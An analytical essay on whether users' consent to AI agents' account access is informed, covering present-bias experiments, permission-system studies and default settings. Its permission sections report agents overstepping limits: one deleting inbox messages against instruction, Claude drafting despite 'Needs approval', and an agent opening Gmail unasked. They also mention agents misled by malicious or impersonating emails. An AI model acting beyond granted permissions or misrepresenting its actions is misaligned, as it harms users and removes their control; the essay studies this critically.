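Economists try to separate impatience from uncertainty by asking what people would pay for. People who expect to be tempted may pay to remove a future option, much as a gambler might leave credit cards at home, while those who expect to learn more may pay to keep an option. *Pre-Commitment and Flexibility in a Time Decision Experiment* (Casari, 2006) calls the first preference pre-commitment and the second flexibility. With AI agents, a user worried about their own impatience might want a lock that hides the "always allow" button during working hours. A user unsure about the risks might want the agent's account access to expire after two weeks.

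The test works only for people who understand their own situation. A person who doesn't know they are impatient won't pay for a lock, and one who doesn't expect to learn anything won't pay to wait.

### Cofone's voucher experiment

Cofone ran this test on a privacy choice. The survey company Qualtrics recruited people across the United States for a one-minute questionnaire about spending, which asked about their favourite coffee and avoided the word "privacy". As a reward, participants chose either a private $5 Starbucks voucher or a $7 one that required them to agree to have their name and favourite drink published on a promotional website. The survey received 357 valid responses.

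Participants could choose immediately or wait for an email a week later, which would tell them more about the website. The vouchers arrived a week after that email, regardless of when people chose. Cofone randomly varied the price of waiting. One group lost a dollar by choosing later, another lost a dollar by choosing immediately, and the timing made no financial difference for the control group.

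| Group | Vouchers if chosen now | Vouchers if chosen later | Took private now | Took disclosure now | Chose "later" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (119) | $5 or $7 | $5 or $7 | 30 (25.2%) | 63 (52.9%) | 26 (21.8%) |
| Waiting costs $1 (118) | $5 or $7 | $4 or $6 | 24 (20.3%) | 77 (65.3%) | 17 (14.4%) |
| Choosing now costs $1 (120) | $4 or $6 | $5 or $7 | 12 (10.0%) | 35 (29.2%) | 73 (60.8%) |

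Cofone interprets the 14.4% who gave up a dollar to wait as paying for flexibility, and the 10% who gave up a dollar to take the private voucher immediately as paying for commitment. He gives more weight to how each group's choices differed from the control group's. Charging for an early choice raised the share choosing "later" by 39 percentage points, while charging for a late choice lowered it by only 7, a difference that was not statistically significant. He concludes that people prefer flexibility, that uncertainty is the main reason they discount future privacy, and that "privacy paradox" is therefore a misnomer.

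### Does the experiment support his conclusion?

The rise to 60.8% may reflect only the extra dollar people got for clicking "later", not uncertainty. In that group, somebody who had already decided to publish their name could get $7 instead of $6 by clicking "later", and somebody who had decided not to could get $5 instead of $4.

The comparison between 39 points and 7 is also lopsided, because far more people could switch to "later" than away from it. In the control group, 78% chose "immediately" and 22% chose "later", so the "later" share could not have fallen by more than 22 points. A dollar shifted about half of those choosing "immediately" and about a third of those choosing "later". The second figure is very imprecise. Cofone's margin of error runs from a fall of about 60% to a rise of 15%, so people choosing "later" may have responded to a dollar just as strongly as those choosing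 "immediately".

The direct comparison avoids this problem but involves very few people, as Cofone acknowledges. Seventeen participants paid for flexibility and 12 for commitment. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly 30% of the time (z ≈ 1). To detect a true difference of this size reliably, he would have needed about 860 people in each group, seven times as many as he had.

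The 12 may not have been paying for commitment. Another 35 people in the same group gave up a dollar to have their names published immediately, so they can't have been protecting themselves from a temptation to disclose. They probably wanted to be finished or didn't read the offer closely, and some of the 12 may have had the same reasons. In total, 47 people paid a dollar to settle the matter and 17 paid a dollar to leave it open.

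One pattern in the data does favour Cofone, although he doesn't emphasise it. If people had settled early to lock in their privacy, the private voucher should have been especially popular among those who paid to settle early. But only 26% of them chose it, compared with 32% of the early choosers in the control group. The experiment therefore gives no sign that people wanted to bind themselves to privacy.

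### Why missing commitment proves little

People with strong present bias would have had little reason to bind themselves in this experiment, because nothing in it was immediate. The vouchers were two weeks away at the first choice and one week away at the second. In Acquisti's model, β discounts both vouchers equally at both times, so nobody would expect to be tempted. Cofone designed the first choice to involve little temptation, but he accepts that people may be tempted to use an app that then collects their data. Someone deciding whether to connect an agent faces that kind of temptation, because the agent can clear their inbox the same afternoon.

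Present-biased people often decline to bind themselves even when they have reason to. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, modelled a person with a β of 0.7 who keeps putting off an hour-long task, which would take about $20 worth of their time, and loses $5 for each day of delay. Even when a binding deadline was free, the person preferred to stay flexible because they might be busy that day. Charging $5 for the deadline removed most of the remaining cases in which anyone would want one. So preferring flexibility isn't evidence against present bias.

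Choosing a commitment is not good evidence of present bias either. Carrera, Royer and colleagues found in *Who Chooses Commitment?* that about half of the people who signed contracts to go to the gym more also signed contracts to go less. Signing had little to do with how inconsistent people were over time.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. The definitions of commitment and flexibility above come from Casari's experiment with delayed payments, which found demand for both. In the journal version, Casari (2009) concluded that widespread commitment favoured an explanation based on people's preferences over one based on uncertainty, the opposite of Cofone's conclusion. In *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) asked people whether they would rather sit through 20 minutes of annoying noise today, in two weeks or in four. About two-thirds wanted to get it over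 with. The researchers had arranged the choices so that temptation alone couldn't make anyone change their mind. Many people still changed theirs, and 44 of the 114 with usable data showed demand for flexibility.

Uncertainty can look like present bias, and it can also hide it. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, point out that the present is known and the future is risky, so people who dislike risk can appear present-biased. Reddinger (2025) measured far greater present bias when a decision's consequence was certain as well as immediate. A tidy inbox is nearly certain and immediate, unlike a coffee voucher due in two weeks.

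### Coffee orders and mailboxes

Cofone deliberately chose harmless data, which let him measure how much people value privacy for its own sake. Participants knew that the website wouldn't show their age, ethnicity or postcode, and few people could be hurt if it published that they like lattes. But the experiment was about uncertain harm, and this choice of data left very little of it.

An email could also settle the uncertainty in the experiment. Someone who connects a mailbox to an agent doesn't know what the company will infer from it, who might obtain it in a breach or what the agent will do with it next year, and an email next week won't tell them. Even in the easier case, 78% of the control group didn't wait for free information. Cofone suggests that they wanted to avoid the effort of coming back, which is reasonable, but letting an immediate nuisance outweigh a later benefit is also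 consistent with present bias.

Structural uncertainty still matters, because even a perfectly patient person connecting a mailbox wouldn't know the odds. Cofone is right that a decision made without knowing them can still be rational. But his experiment doesn't establish that this ignorance, rather than impatience or an extra dollar, drives people's choices.

### What each explanation predicts

Another approach is to ask how users would react if their situation changed. The predictions below are about people who say they value privacy and now give an agent access to an account.

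| If this changed | Privacy calculus | Digital resignation | Present bias | Structural uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are made vivid | Fewer connect if the risk is larger than they thought | Little change, since they already expect the worst | Little change while the harm stays distant | Large change if the warning gives real odds, less if it only alarms |
| Refusing becomes easy | Small change, among people for whom the effort tipped the balance | Little change unless they see that refusing works | Many more refuse | Little change, since the odds are as unclear as before |
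| An equally useful private product appears | Most switch if switching is cheap | Few switch, because they doubt the promise | New users choose it, existing users put off switching | People switch if they can check the promise |
| The agent becomes more useful | More connect | More connect, since they see little left to lose | More connect if the benefit is immediate | More connect, preferably on a trial |
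| Access can be undone | More connect | Little change, because they doubt that deletion works | More connect, and few get round to undoing it | More connect, and they reconsider when they learn something |

Making the agent more useful would tell researchers the least, because more people would connect their accounts under all four explanations. Making refusal easy would tell them more. If one extra button sharply raised refusals, most of the people who changed their minds had probably neither made a deliberate trade-off nor given up hope.

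The cinema-ticket experiment is a rough precedent for the arrival of a private product. When prices were equal, most buyers chose the seller that asked for less data, so few of them can have thought that protecting their data was pointless. But switching agents is harder than choosing a ticket seller, because someone who has spent months teaching an agent their habits would have to start again with another.

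The prediction about undoing access needs a careful test, because the offer itself can change people's decisions. *The impact of reversibility on the decision to disclose personal information* (Peer and Acquisti, 2016) reports three studies in which some participants were told that they could revise their answers later and others that they couldn't. Both groups disclosed less than people who were told nothing, because participants took any mention of reversibility as a hint that the information was sensitive. A prominent "you can disconnect at any time" might therefore discourage some users from granting access, even if the ability to disconnect makes the agent safer for them. Researchers would need to vary the notice and the ability to disconnect separately.

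### An experiment with real account grants

*Beliefs about Choice Reversals* (Coutts and Toussaert, 2025) describes a planned experiment that would adapt well to agents. The 1,000 participants decide how much of a tedious on-screen task to do in a week's time, then decide again when the day comes. Between the two decisions, they can pay a penny to remove an option from next week's menu or to add one. The sum is so small that hardly anyone will choose an option just for the money. Participants also state how likely they are to pick each option, so that the researchers can tell people who are unsure from those who are confident but wrong.

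A version for agents could offer people a month's free use of a working agent and run as follows.

1. On a Monday, participants decide which accounts the agent may read, and where it may send messages without asking, from the following Monday. They answer questions to show that they understand each permission. They also estimate the chance of a harm they would mind, once if they connect the account and once if they refuse, and give a range for each.
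2. For a penny each, they can remove options from next week's screen, such as "always allow", or add options, such as an account grant that expires after two weeks.
3. During the week, a random half receive a record of the agent's past mistakes and an account of what its company keeps. Separately, a random half see an outside audit confirming that the agent never read accounts whose owners had refused.
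4. On the second Monday everyone chooses again, and the agent starts work immediately. For some participants, chosen at random, refusing takes one tap, and for others it takes five.
5. For a month, the researchers log what people connect, what they disconnect and when.

Present-biased participants would grant more on the second Monday than they had planned, even if they had learned nothing new, and some would have paid to hide "always allow" from themselves. Uncertain participants would give wide ranges, change their choices after reading the record of mistakes, and buy grants that expire. Resigned participants would expect nearly the same harm whether they connected or refused, and the audit would make more of them refuse. Participants following the privacy calculus would grant access in line with their own estimates, regardless of how many taps it took to refuse.

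As a further precaution, suggested by the gym contracts, the researchers could sell a lock that removes the option to refuse. Anyone who buys both that lock and the one on "always allow" is probably clicking on whatever they see, so their purchases are weak evidence of temptation.

Such a study would put real mailboxes at risk, so the researchers should use an agent that keeps nothing after the month is over. Telling participants this would remove much of the uncertainty the researchers want to study, but withholding it would mean that participants consent to the experiment without knowing a fact that matters to them. One compromise is to tell everyone after the first Monday's choices but before the agent starts, though the researchers would then learn less from the second Monday.

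### Different reasons for the same click

Each of the four explanations could be true of some users, even if only one describes the typical user. Suppose 1,000 people connect their mailboxes, 500 because they think it is worth it, 200 because they have given up, 200 out of impatience and 100 because they can't judge the risk. If an easier way to refuse changed the minds of half the impatient users and nobody else, total connections would fall by only 10%. A researcher who looked only at the total might conclude that the effort of refusing hardly matters, even though it determined what 100 people chose. The experiment should therefore follow each person through several choices instead of comparing group averages once.

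One person can also have several of these reasons, and they may change over time. A woman connects her mailbox on a busy afternoon because the agent will save her an hour that day. She has no idea how likely a leak is, so no particular fear stops her. In the spring she reads about a breach at another company and means to disconnect the mailbox, but keeps putting it off. A year later she leaves it connected because she assumes somebody has already copied the emails.

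## Can better permission design make consent informed?

The woman who left her mailbox connected decided only once, a year ago, to give the agent access, and it has worked there ever since. Whether she agreed to a particular action depends on how the product handles permission while the agent works. The agent may show her a permission prompt, apply a rule she set earlier, guess what she would want, or go ahead without doing any of these.

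### What happened on phones

Smartphone makers faced a simpler version of this problem. Android phones used to show an app's permissions when the user installed it. *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (Felt et al., 2012) studied how people responded. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites that study as evidence that people may overlook or misunderstand permissions. Yan also cites a field study of how apps use permissions (Wijesekera et al., 2015) for the point that context can decide whether an action is acceptable. For example, someone who lets a map app see their location may expect it to look during a drive, but not while the phone is in a drawer.

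Phones have since largely moved from asking for permissions at installation to asking when an app first needs them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* why neither method suits agents well. At installation, nobody knows which data a future task will require. Asking at the moment of use works on phones because an app needs only a few permissions, such as access to the camera or location, while an agent may need several pieces of information for a single task.

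### Enforced permissions and polite requests

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only more text in the model's input, and models usually follow such instructions but not always. To enforce a permission, a separate program has to intercept the agent's request to delete a message and block it if the user's settings don't allow it.

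*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve check the agent's actions with ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time. Several others use a language model to judge the actions or to write the checking code, and one relies on the agent to comply with the permissions. A model that judges actions is harder to predict than ordinary code, and a malicious email can mislead it just as it can mislead the agent.

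Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents, mostly in May and June 2026. Anthropic's chatbot Claude offered three settings for each type of action in a Gmail account: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With drafting set to "Needs approval", Claude repeatedly created drafts without asking. It said it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, and a user who asks for one presumably wants it. But "Needs approval" implies that the user will be asked, and the researchers found no setting that guaranteed this. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that its permissions covered, but its agent mode, which works through a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking.

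Withdrawing a permission can be just as unreliable. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept permission to delete files in old sessions, and the app offered no way to revoke it. In *AC4A*, a research system by Sharma and Grossman (2026), a user can write a sentence granting access to their calendar for July, then review and edit the formal permission the software produces from it. But if two such permissions overlap, removing one may leave the access in place.

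Even a perfectly enforced prompt informs the user only if the agent then does what the prompt described. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that an agent had done something different from what the practitioner expected when approving the action. In their survey, 62.6% of practitioners doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

All but one of the 21 proposals also assume that the company running the agent is trustworthy. These systems can limit what an agent reads and does, but they do little for a user who worries about what the company keeps.

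### One email task, four designs

Suppose an illustrator asks her agent to email her March invoices to her accountant. A week later, someone writes from an unfamiliar address, claims to work for the accountant and asks for the illustrator's bank statements. The agent proposes to send them. Four permission designs would handle the agent's two emails differently.

| Design | Who decides | When | On what information |
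|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each action | The illustrator | Just before each email goes out | The recipient, text and attachments, if the prompt shows them |
| Rules written beforehand | The illustrator | Before the agent starts work | A broad category, such as sending messages |
| Permissions predicted from past choices | A model | Just before each email goes out | Her earlier answers and those of similar users |
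| Standing permissions within a boundary | The illustrator, then software applying her choice | At the first email, and again when a later one crosses the boundary | The files and recipient of the email in front of her |

A prompt for each action gives her a chance to notice the strange address, but only if she reads the second prompt more carefully than she needed to read the first.

A rule that allows all sending would let the assistant send both emails, and a rule that forbids sending would also block the invoices. She could choose "ask", but then she would have to answer prompts again.

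A predictor might approve the second request because she has always approved sending financial papers to her accountant, or refuse it because she usually withholds bank details, and she wouldn't know which until it happened.

With a bounded permission, she could approve the first email by choosing "always allow files from the invoices folder to this address". The bank statements come from another folder and would go to another address, so the software would need her approval again. This design handles the example best, but she could also choose a wider boundary that lets the second email through.

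### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Yan compared three approaches with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through the same 18 actions, from clearing an inbox to preparing for a flight. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling, and reading private messages.

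One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had screened the actions in advance. It allowed eight and referred the other ten, including all seven extra ones, to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Prompt for every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
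|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest extra actions. The difference from the group that saw every prompt was statistically significant, but the difference from the model-screened group was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

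The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask". People approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. That rate is high partly because it leaves out people who had chosen "never". But people in this group still approved 54% of all their extra actions by hand, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Yan's data can't explain the difference. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that the dangerous cases were already covered.

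Yan calls the extra actions "overreach", meaning that the task didn't require them, but approving one isn't always a mistake. Somebody might be glad of an agent that suggests $12 travel insurance, and if the prompt describes the purchase plainly, approving it is quite good consent. The private-data rules are more troubling. Every private-data action in the simulation went beyond the task, so choosing "never" wouldn't have hindered the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 then let the agent read private messages. Participants couldn't have known in advance that "never" wouldn't get in the way, and they may be more protective of their own messages than of simulated ones.

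Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs. A company that asked users whether they felt in control would learn very little about how well its permission screen protected them.

A real product would also have to work out which rule covers which action. Yan built software in which a language model sorted agents' tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but caused more needless interruptions. Even if ordinary code enforces a rule perfectly, a deletion can still get through because a model put it in the wrong category.

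### Smaller standing permissions

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested bounded permissions in *Options, Not Clicks*. Their software, ConLeash, records where a request gets its data, where the data will go, how sensitive the data is and what the action does. A user's approval covers later requests that stay within the same limits on all four. Users can also write rules in plain language, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone, and no later approval overrides these rules.

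Before the test, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Each then did three tasks with ordinary prompts and three with ConLeash. They chose "always allow" in 13.3% of decisions with the ordinary prompts and 46.3% with ConLeash. The 13.3% is surprisingly low, given what most of them had said about their habits. They were probably more careful than usual because they were in a study, so it is hard to say how they would use ConLeash in everyday life.

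People chose standing permissions more often with ConLeash, but each one covered less. ConLeash handled 41.9% of the agent's requests under permissions that users had already given, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. Perhaps they liked having precise options, or perhaps they still wanted to dismiss prompts and felt less guilty doing so with ConLeash. A person who clicks without reading grants less access, because ConLeash prompts them again when a request falls outside the permission's boundary. This improves what consent covers, even if the person is no better informed.

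Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions by six developers, with 1,435 agent requests, and found 291 occasions when a request went beyond what the developer had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these, Claude Code's automatic check caught six, and an ordinary "always allow" permission caught none. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers defined going beyond approval in the terms ConLeash uses, while Claude Code's check looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. Many of the 291 may have been harmless. Even so, a developer prompted only on these occasions would answer about six prompts per session, compared with about 29 if every request needed approval.

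Boundaries also have to match distinctions users care about. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 limits participants wrote, and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". It couldn't express "allow for today", and it had trouble with a ban on inviting outsiders to calendar events because it couldn't tell which email addresses belonged to outsiders. For Matt Robb's keyboard, a useful boundary would have let Muse confirm that the item was available but made it ask before giving out his address. The software would then need to recognise a home address in a casual message to a buyer. ConLeash uses a language model for that kind of classification and ordinary code only for the decision that follows.

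### Predicting the answer

Wu and colleagues tried to spare users most permission questions by predicting their answers. They asked 203 American adults to train an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 questions each. For each piece of data, participants could answer "always share", "never share", or yes or no for this occasion only. The researchers' predictor combined a language model, which read a person's earlier answers and some facts about them, with a program that found people with similar answers, as film recommendation services do.

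The predictor matched people's answers 85.1% of the time. A program that approved everything would have been right 69% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers were approvals. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than approving everything, though it predicted most refusals correctly. Even with the full history, it would have shared about 15% of the items that people had said never to share, or roughly 350 out of 2,319.

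When Wu and colleagues kept only the predictions the model was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. Predictions were always correct for hobbies but only 59% correct for payment details, where errors matter more.

The test also left out the hardest cases, because Wu and colleagues scored the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, more than half of people's answers applied to one occasion only. For email at work, 27.7% of answers were "always share" and 53.6% were "yes, but ask me next time". Somebody who gives the second answer has said they want to be asked again, and a predictor that skips the question overrides that preference even if it predicts their next answer correctly.

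*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether models could predict people's privacy choices without that training, using what people say about themselves. It gave nine language models, all from early 2026, information about 1,000 participants in five earlier studies, including Wu and colleagues', and had them predict how each person answered questions about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% when it knew nothing about the person. Most questions had four or five possible answers, which made this harder than predicting yes or no. Bigger models and longer reasoning hardly helped.

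People's stated privacy attitudes were often less useful for predicting their behaviour than their experience with AI. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox, the mismatch between people's stated privacy concerns and their behaviour. A simpler explanation is that general attitudes are a poor guide to particular choices, as Solove argued. The "behaviour" that the models had to predict also consisted of questionnaire answers, so the result is better evidence of a gap between two kinds of answer than of a gap between what people say and what they do.

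### Which choices should the software copy?

A predictor relies on a person's past decisions for its accuracy, but the privacy paradox casts doubt on whether those decisions reflect what the person wants. A perfect predictor of Matt Robb's decisions would have pressed "always allow", as he did. A predictor would also repeat approvals that someone gave when tired, even when they are alert.

Wu and colleagues' training data shows a mild form of the problem. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant asked for data that the task didn't need. When participants mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. The predictor's score counts each answer it learned from as correct, even if the person had misunderstood the request. The researchers had also asked people about privacy beforehand and warned them that the assistant might request too much. These were fairly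 good conditions for careful choices, so clicks collected during a working day would be worse training data.

Following stated preferences has the opposite problem. Participants withheld their social security number in about 46% of the cases where the task required it, and their passport information in 54%. An assistant that treated those answers as firm rules would leave some flights unbooked and tax forms unfiled. The answers weren't necessarily mistakes, though, because a person can want the flight and also want to type in the passport number themselves, a preference that neither "share" nor "refuse" expresses.

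One partial solution is to let past approvals suggest a rule without putting it into force. Yan proposes that after someone has repeatedly approved messages to one recipient, the software could offer a standing permission for that recipient alone and keep asking about new recipients. The user would still have to read the offer, but it would be one sentence about a person they know. If a user's stated limit conflicts with their past clicks, the software should ask, because one of them may be wrong.

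Designers could also collect better evidence of consent than clicks. Once a week, an agent could show its user a few of the things it disclosed, with the recipients' names, and ask which they would allow again. Users would answer when no task was waiting, and after seeing what their permission had led to. There is some evidence that people want this. When Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, had 116 Americans rank nine ideas for privacy tools, an agent that periodically checks whether a person's preferences have changed came second. The participants were judging storyboards, though, and might soon tire of a real weekly review.

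Researchers could use the same review to judge models that predict people's choices. A model that matches 85% of people's clicks might match far fewer of their opinions after they see what was shared, and the match with those later opinions is what matters for consent.

### Is a predicted permission consent?

Consent is something a person does, so an accurate prediction that they would agree is not consent. If a neighbour knows you well enough to be 94% sure that you would lend them your car, and takes it without asking, you have not consented. You may not mind, but that is because you are forgiving or the trip was harmless. Doctors do sometimes act on a guess about what an unconscious patient would want, but they do it because they can't ask, whereas an agent can usually ask its user by sending a notification.

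A defender of prediction could reply that people often delegate such judgements. A manager who tells an assistant to deal with the post has agreed to decisions that neither can list in advance, and doesn't need to approve each letter. Likewise, a user who knowingly switches on a predictor has consented to something.

That is right, but they have consented to being represented by a guess, which is a standing permission without clear limits. The manager knows roughly how the assistant thinks, can explain what went wrong last time, and can expect a question when something unusual arrives. A user can't easily find out what a predictor has concluded from their last 200 clicks. This kind of consent is reasonable for decisions where the user could live with a wrong answer. Even the most confident quarter of Wu and colleagues' predictions were wrong about once in every 18 requests. That error rate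 is tolerable for film preferences but much too high for medical letters.

Wrongly predicting that a user would approve can also do more harm than wrongly predicting that they would refuse. An agent needs no consent to leave a message unsent, and a quick question to the user can fix a mistaken refusal. But if the agent wrongly predicts approval, it can show a private email to someone who will remember it. Designers could therefore let an agent refuse or ask the user based on any prediction, but let it act on a predicted approval only within limits the user has chosen and only when the action can be undone. Outside those limits, a company might still argue for going ahead, perhaps because the disclosure is trivial and hardly anyone objects to it. It would then have to defend the disclosure as harmless and could not claim that the user had consented.

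## Which default settings follow from each explanation?

People who never open a permission screen get the default settings. An agent that someone downloads usually starts without access to any account, so its defaults cover details such as whether it may send messages without being asked. When an assistant comes with a phone or an email service, its maker decides whether it has access from the first day.

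### Why people keep the setting they are given

*Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) reports an early test on privacy. The researchers asked people online whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys, wording the question either positively ("notify me") or negatively. Some people had to choose an answer, while others found one already selected. Averaged over the two wordings, about 80% agreed to be contacted when they had to choose, 83% when agreement was preselected, and 52% when refusal was.

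That result may not be reliable. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the study using a preregistered plan and found no evidence of a default effect. FORRT's replication record *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* lists this failed replication and a mixed result from 2022. The two entries have nearly the same title and the same lead author, so they may be versions of one project.

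The wider evidence is stronger. Columbia Business School describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, in which defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. A shift of 0.68 would mean, for example, that preselecting an option instead of its alternative raises the share of people who choose it from 37% to about 63%. But the effect varied a lot between studies, and *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

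The effort of changing a default can't be the only reason people keep it. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors and let them change any preselected answer with one click. 82% agreed to donate when that was the preselected answer, 42% when the preselected answer was not to donate, and 79% when no answer was preselected.

Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* suggests two further reasons. People may read a default as advice from whoever set it, and they are reluctant to give up an option that already seems theirs. The meta-analysis partly supported this theory. Other people don't notice that they had a choice. With an AI agent, the advice comes from a company with an interest in what the user chooses. A user who didn't notice the setting hasn't agreed to it.

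Companies can also steer people without preselecting an answer. When Johnson, Bellman and Lohse made everyone choose, 88.5% agreed if the question was worded positively and 70.8% if it was worded negatively. An agent's setup screen might show a bright "Continue" button beside a pale "Not now", hide the refusal three menus deep, or ask again every week until the user gives in. These tricks, which designers call dark patterns, leave refusal possible but make it more tiresome than agreeing.

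Since 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Before that, tracking was on by default, and users had to find the setting that limited it. The opt-in rate depends heavily on whom analysts count. Suppose 40 of 100 users have blocked all such requests in their settings, and 24 of the other 60 agree to tracking. An advertiser would probably quote the rate among people who saw the question, which is 40%, while a privacy campaigner would probably quote the rate among all users, which is 24%.

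### A thousand users and one switch

Suppose an email service with 1,000 users adds an agent that can read their mailboxes. Of these users, 300 want this access on, 500 want it off and 200 don't mind. In each group, 70% never change a setting, and the rest choose the setting they want.

If access is on by default and 70% of people never change the setting, 350 of the 500 who want it off will keep access they don't want. If it is off by default, 210 of the 300 who want it on will go without. Off by default therefore leaves 140 fewer people with a setting they don't want. The 70% figure affects the size of this gap but not which default is better. For example, if only 10% never changed the setting, the totals would be 50 and 30.

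Counting people treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be. If going without the agent costs each of the 210 users $100 a year in lost time, the total is $21,000. Unwanted access for 350 people would cost the same if it did an average of $60 of harm to each. If the company could show that the average harm was only $20, it could defend switching access on, even though most users with a preference want it off. But rare disasters can raise the average sharply, since a one-in-500 chance each year of losing $50,000 comes to $100 per person.

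The two groups are also unlikely to be equally passive. A user without access finds out the first time they ask the agent to look for an email, and the software can then offer to turn it on, whereas a user with unwanted access may not notice for years. If that offer reduces the share of the 300 who go without access to 20%, their number falls from 210 to 60. Switching access on for everyone would then make sense only if going without were nearly six times as bad as having unwanted access.

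The service could instead make everyone choose during setup. If one in ten of the 800 people with a preference pressed the wrong button, 80 would end up with a setting they don't want.

| Default | Users with a setting they reject |
|---|---|
| Access on | 350 |
| Access off | 210 |
| Everyone must choose, and one in ten errs | 80 |
| Access off, with an offer when a task needs it | 60 |

The total in the last row holds only if none of the 500 people who want access off accept the offer in a hurry. If a tenth of them did, the total would be 110, which is worse than the total for making everyone choose. The results of both designs depend on how carefully people answer, and the four explanations differ on that.

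### The default each explanation supports

If the privacy calculus is right, people have a fair idea of what access is worth to them, so the service should ask. The yes and no buttons should be side by side and equally prominent, with neither selected. Their order should vary from user to user, because the order of the wallets influenced the MIT students' choices.

Where asking everyone isn't practical, the privacy calculus supports the setting that most informed users pick. The service could identify that setting by asking a random sample of people who have used the agent for some months and seen a list of what it read. It shouldn't just count the people who changed the setting themselves, because they will all have chosen the opposite of the default.

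Digital resignation makes a user's answer to a permission request less trustworthy. A resigned user who wants her email left alone may still press yes, and she won't look for a switch that she expects to do nothing. For her, access should be off by default. If she refuses it, the rest of the email service should work as before, without weekly reminders, and a log should let her check that the agent has stayed out of her mailbox. At work, she can refuse without penalty only if her employer also accepts her refusal.

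Under structural uncertainty, even a careful user can't judge the risk, so the default should limit the harm a mistake can do. Access should be narrow, expire soon and be easy to undo. Narrowness matters most, because disconnecting a mailbox doesn't erase what the agent has already read. To move a dentist's appointment, an agent might need only one month of messages from a mailbox that goes back 12 years. If access expires after two weeks, the user can check what the agent did before renewing it. A user who forgets about the agent loses a convenience, but the agent stops reading their new mail.

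Present bias is a reason for a delay between the decision to connect an agent and the reward. Suppose an agent would save a woman $30 worth of time as soon as it starts but cause an expected harm of $40 much later, and she counts everything after today at half its value. If the agent can start today, she weighs a $30 benefit against a $20 harm and connects it. If she has to wait until tomorrow, she halves the benefit too, to $15, and declines.

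A delay also inconveniences people with good reasons for granting access, such as someone looking for a boarding pass at the airport. It would make more sense for powers that can do lasting damage, such as sending or deleting messages without approval, than for searching recent mail. A service could also let users rule out "always allow" in advance. But present-biased people often decline such commitments, as Laibson's model showed, so this option can't replace a safe default.

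All four explanations support keeping access off until the user chooses to turn it on, though the privacy calculus would allow it to be on by default if most informed users wanted that. An untouched setting is not good evidence of consent under any of them. Once the user agrees, the privacy calculus supports accepting that decision, while the other three give reasons to limit it, delay it or check it later.

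A company that doesn't know which explanation fits which user could still combine most of these defaults. Access would be off at first, and the agent would ask for it when a task needed it. The first grant would cover only recent mail and last two weeks, and the power to send or delete without approval would begin a day after the user asked for it. People who already knew what they wanted would have to make a few extra taps and wait a day. EU law already requires data protection by default, which favors similar settings.

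### Google's change on Android

Google took a different approach with its AI assistant, Gemini. Gizmodo's *Google to Gemini Users* reports that Google emailed some Android users to say that from 7 July 2025 Gemini would help them use Phone, Messages and WhatsApp "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". The email said people could turn these features off in a settings page, but it didn't explain where to find it or exactly what the switch would disable.

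Google called the change good for users because they could now have Gemini send messages and make calls with Gemini Apps Activity off. With that setting off, Google doesn't review their chats or use them to improve its models. This defence is better than the headlines suggested, because the change separates access from the data agreement, and people can refuse to let Google use their chats without losing the features. Someone who worries about digital resignation should welcome that, because it makes one kind of refusal easier.

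But some people may have turned Gemini Apps Activity off because they wanted to keep Gemini away from their messages. The change connected it anyway, and they had to find a different setting to disconnect it. Google could have provided the same benefit by leaving the connection off and asking for permission the first time someone told Gemini to send a WhatsApp message.

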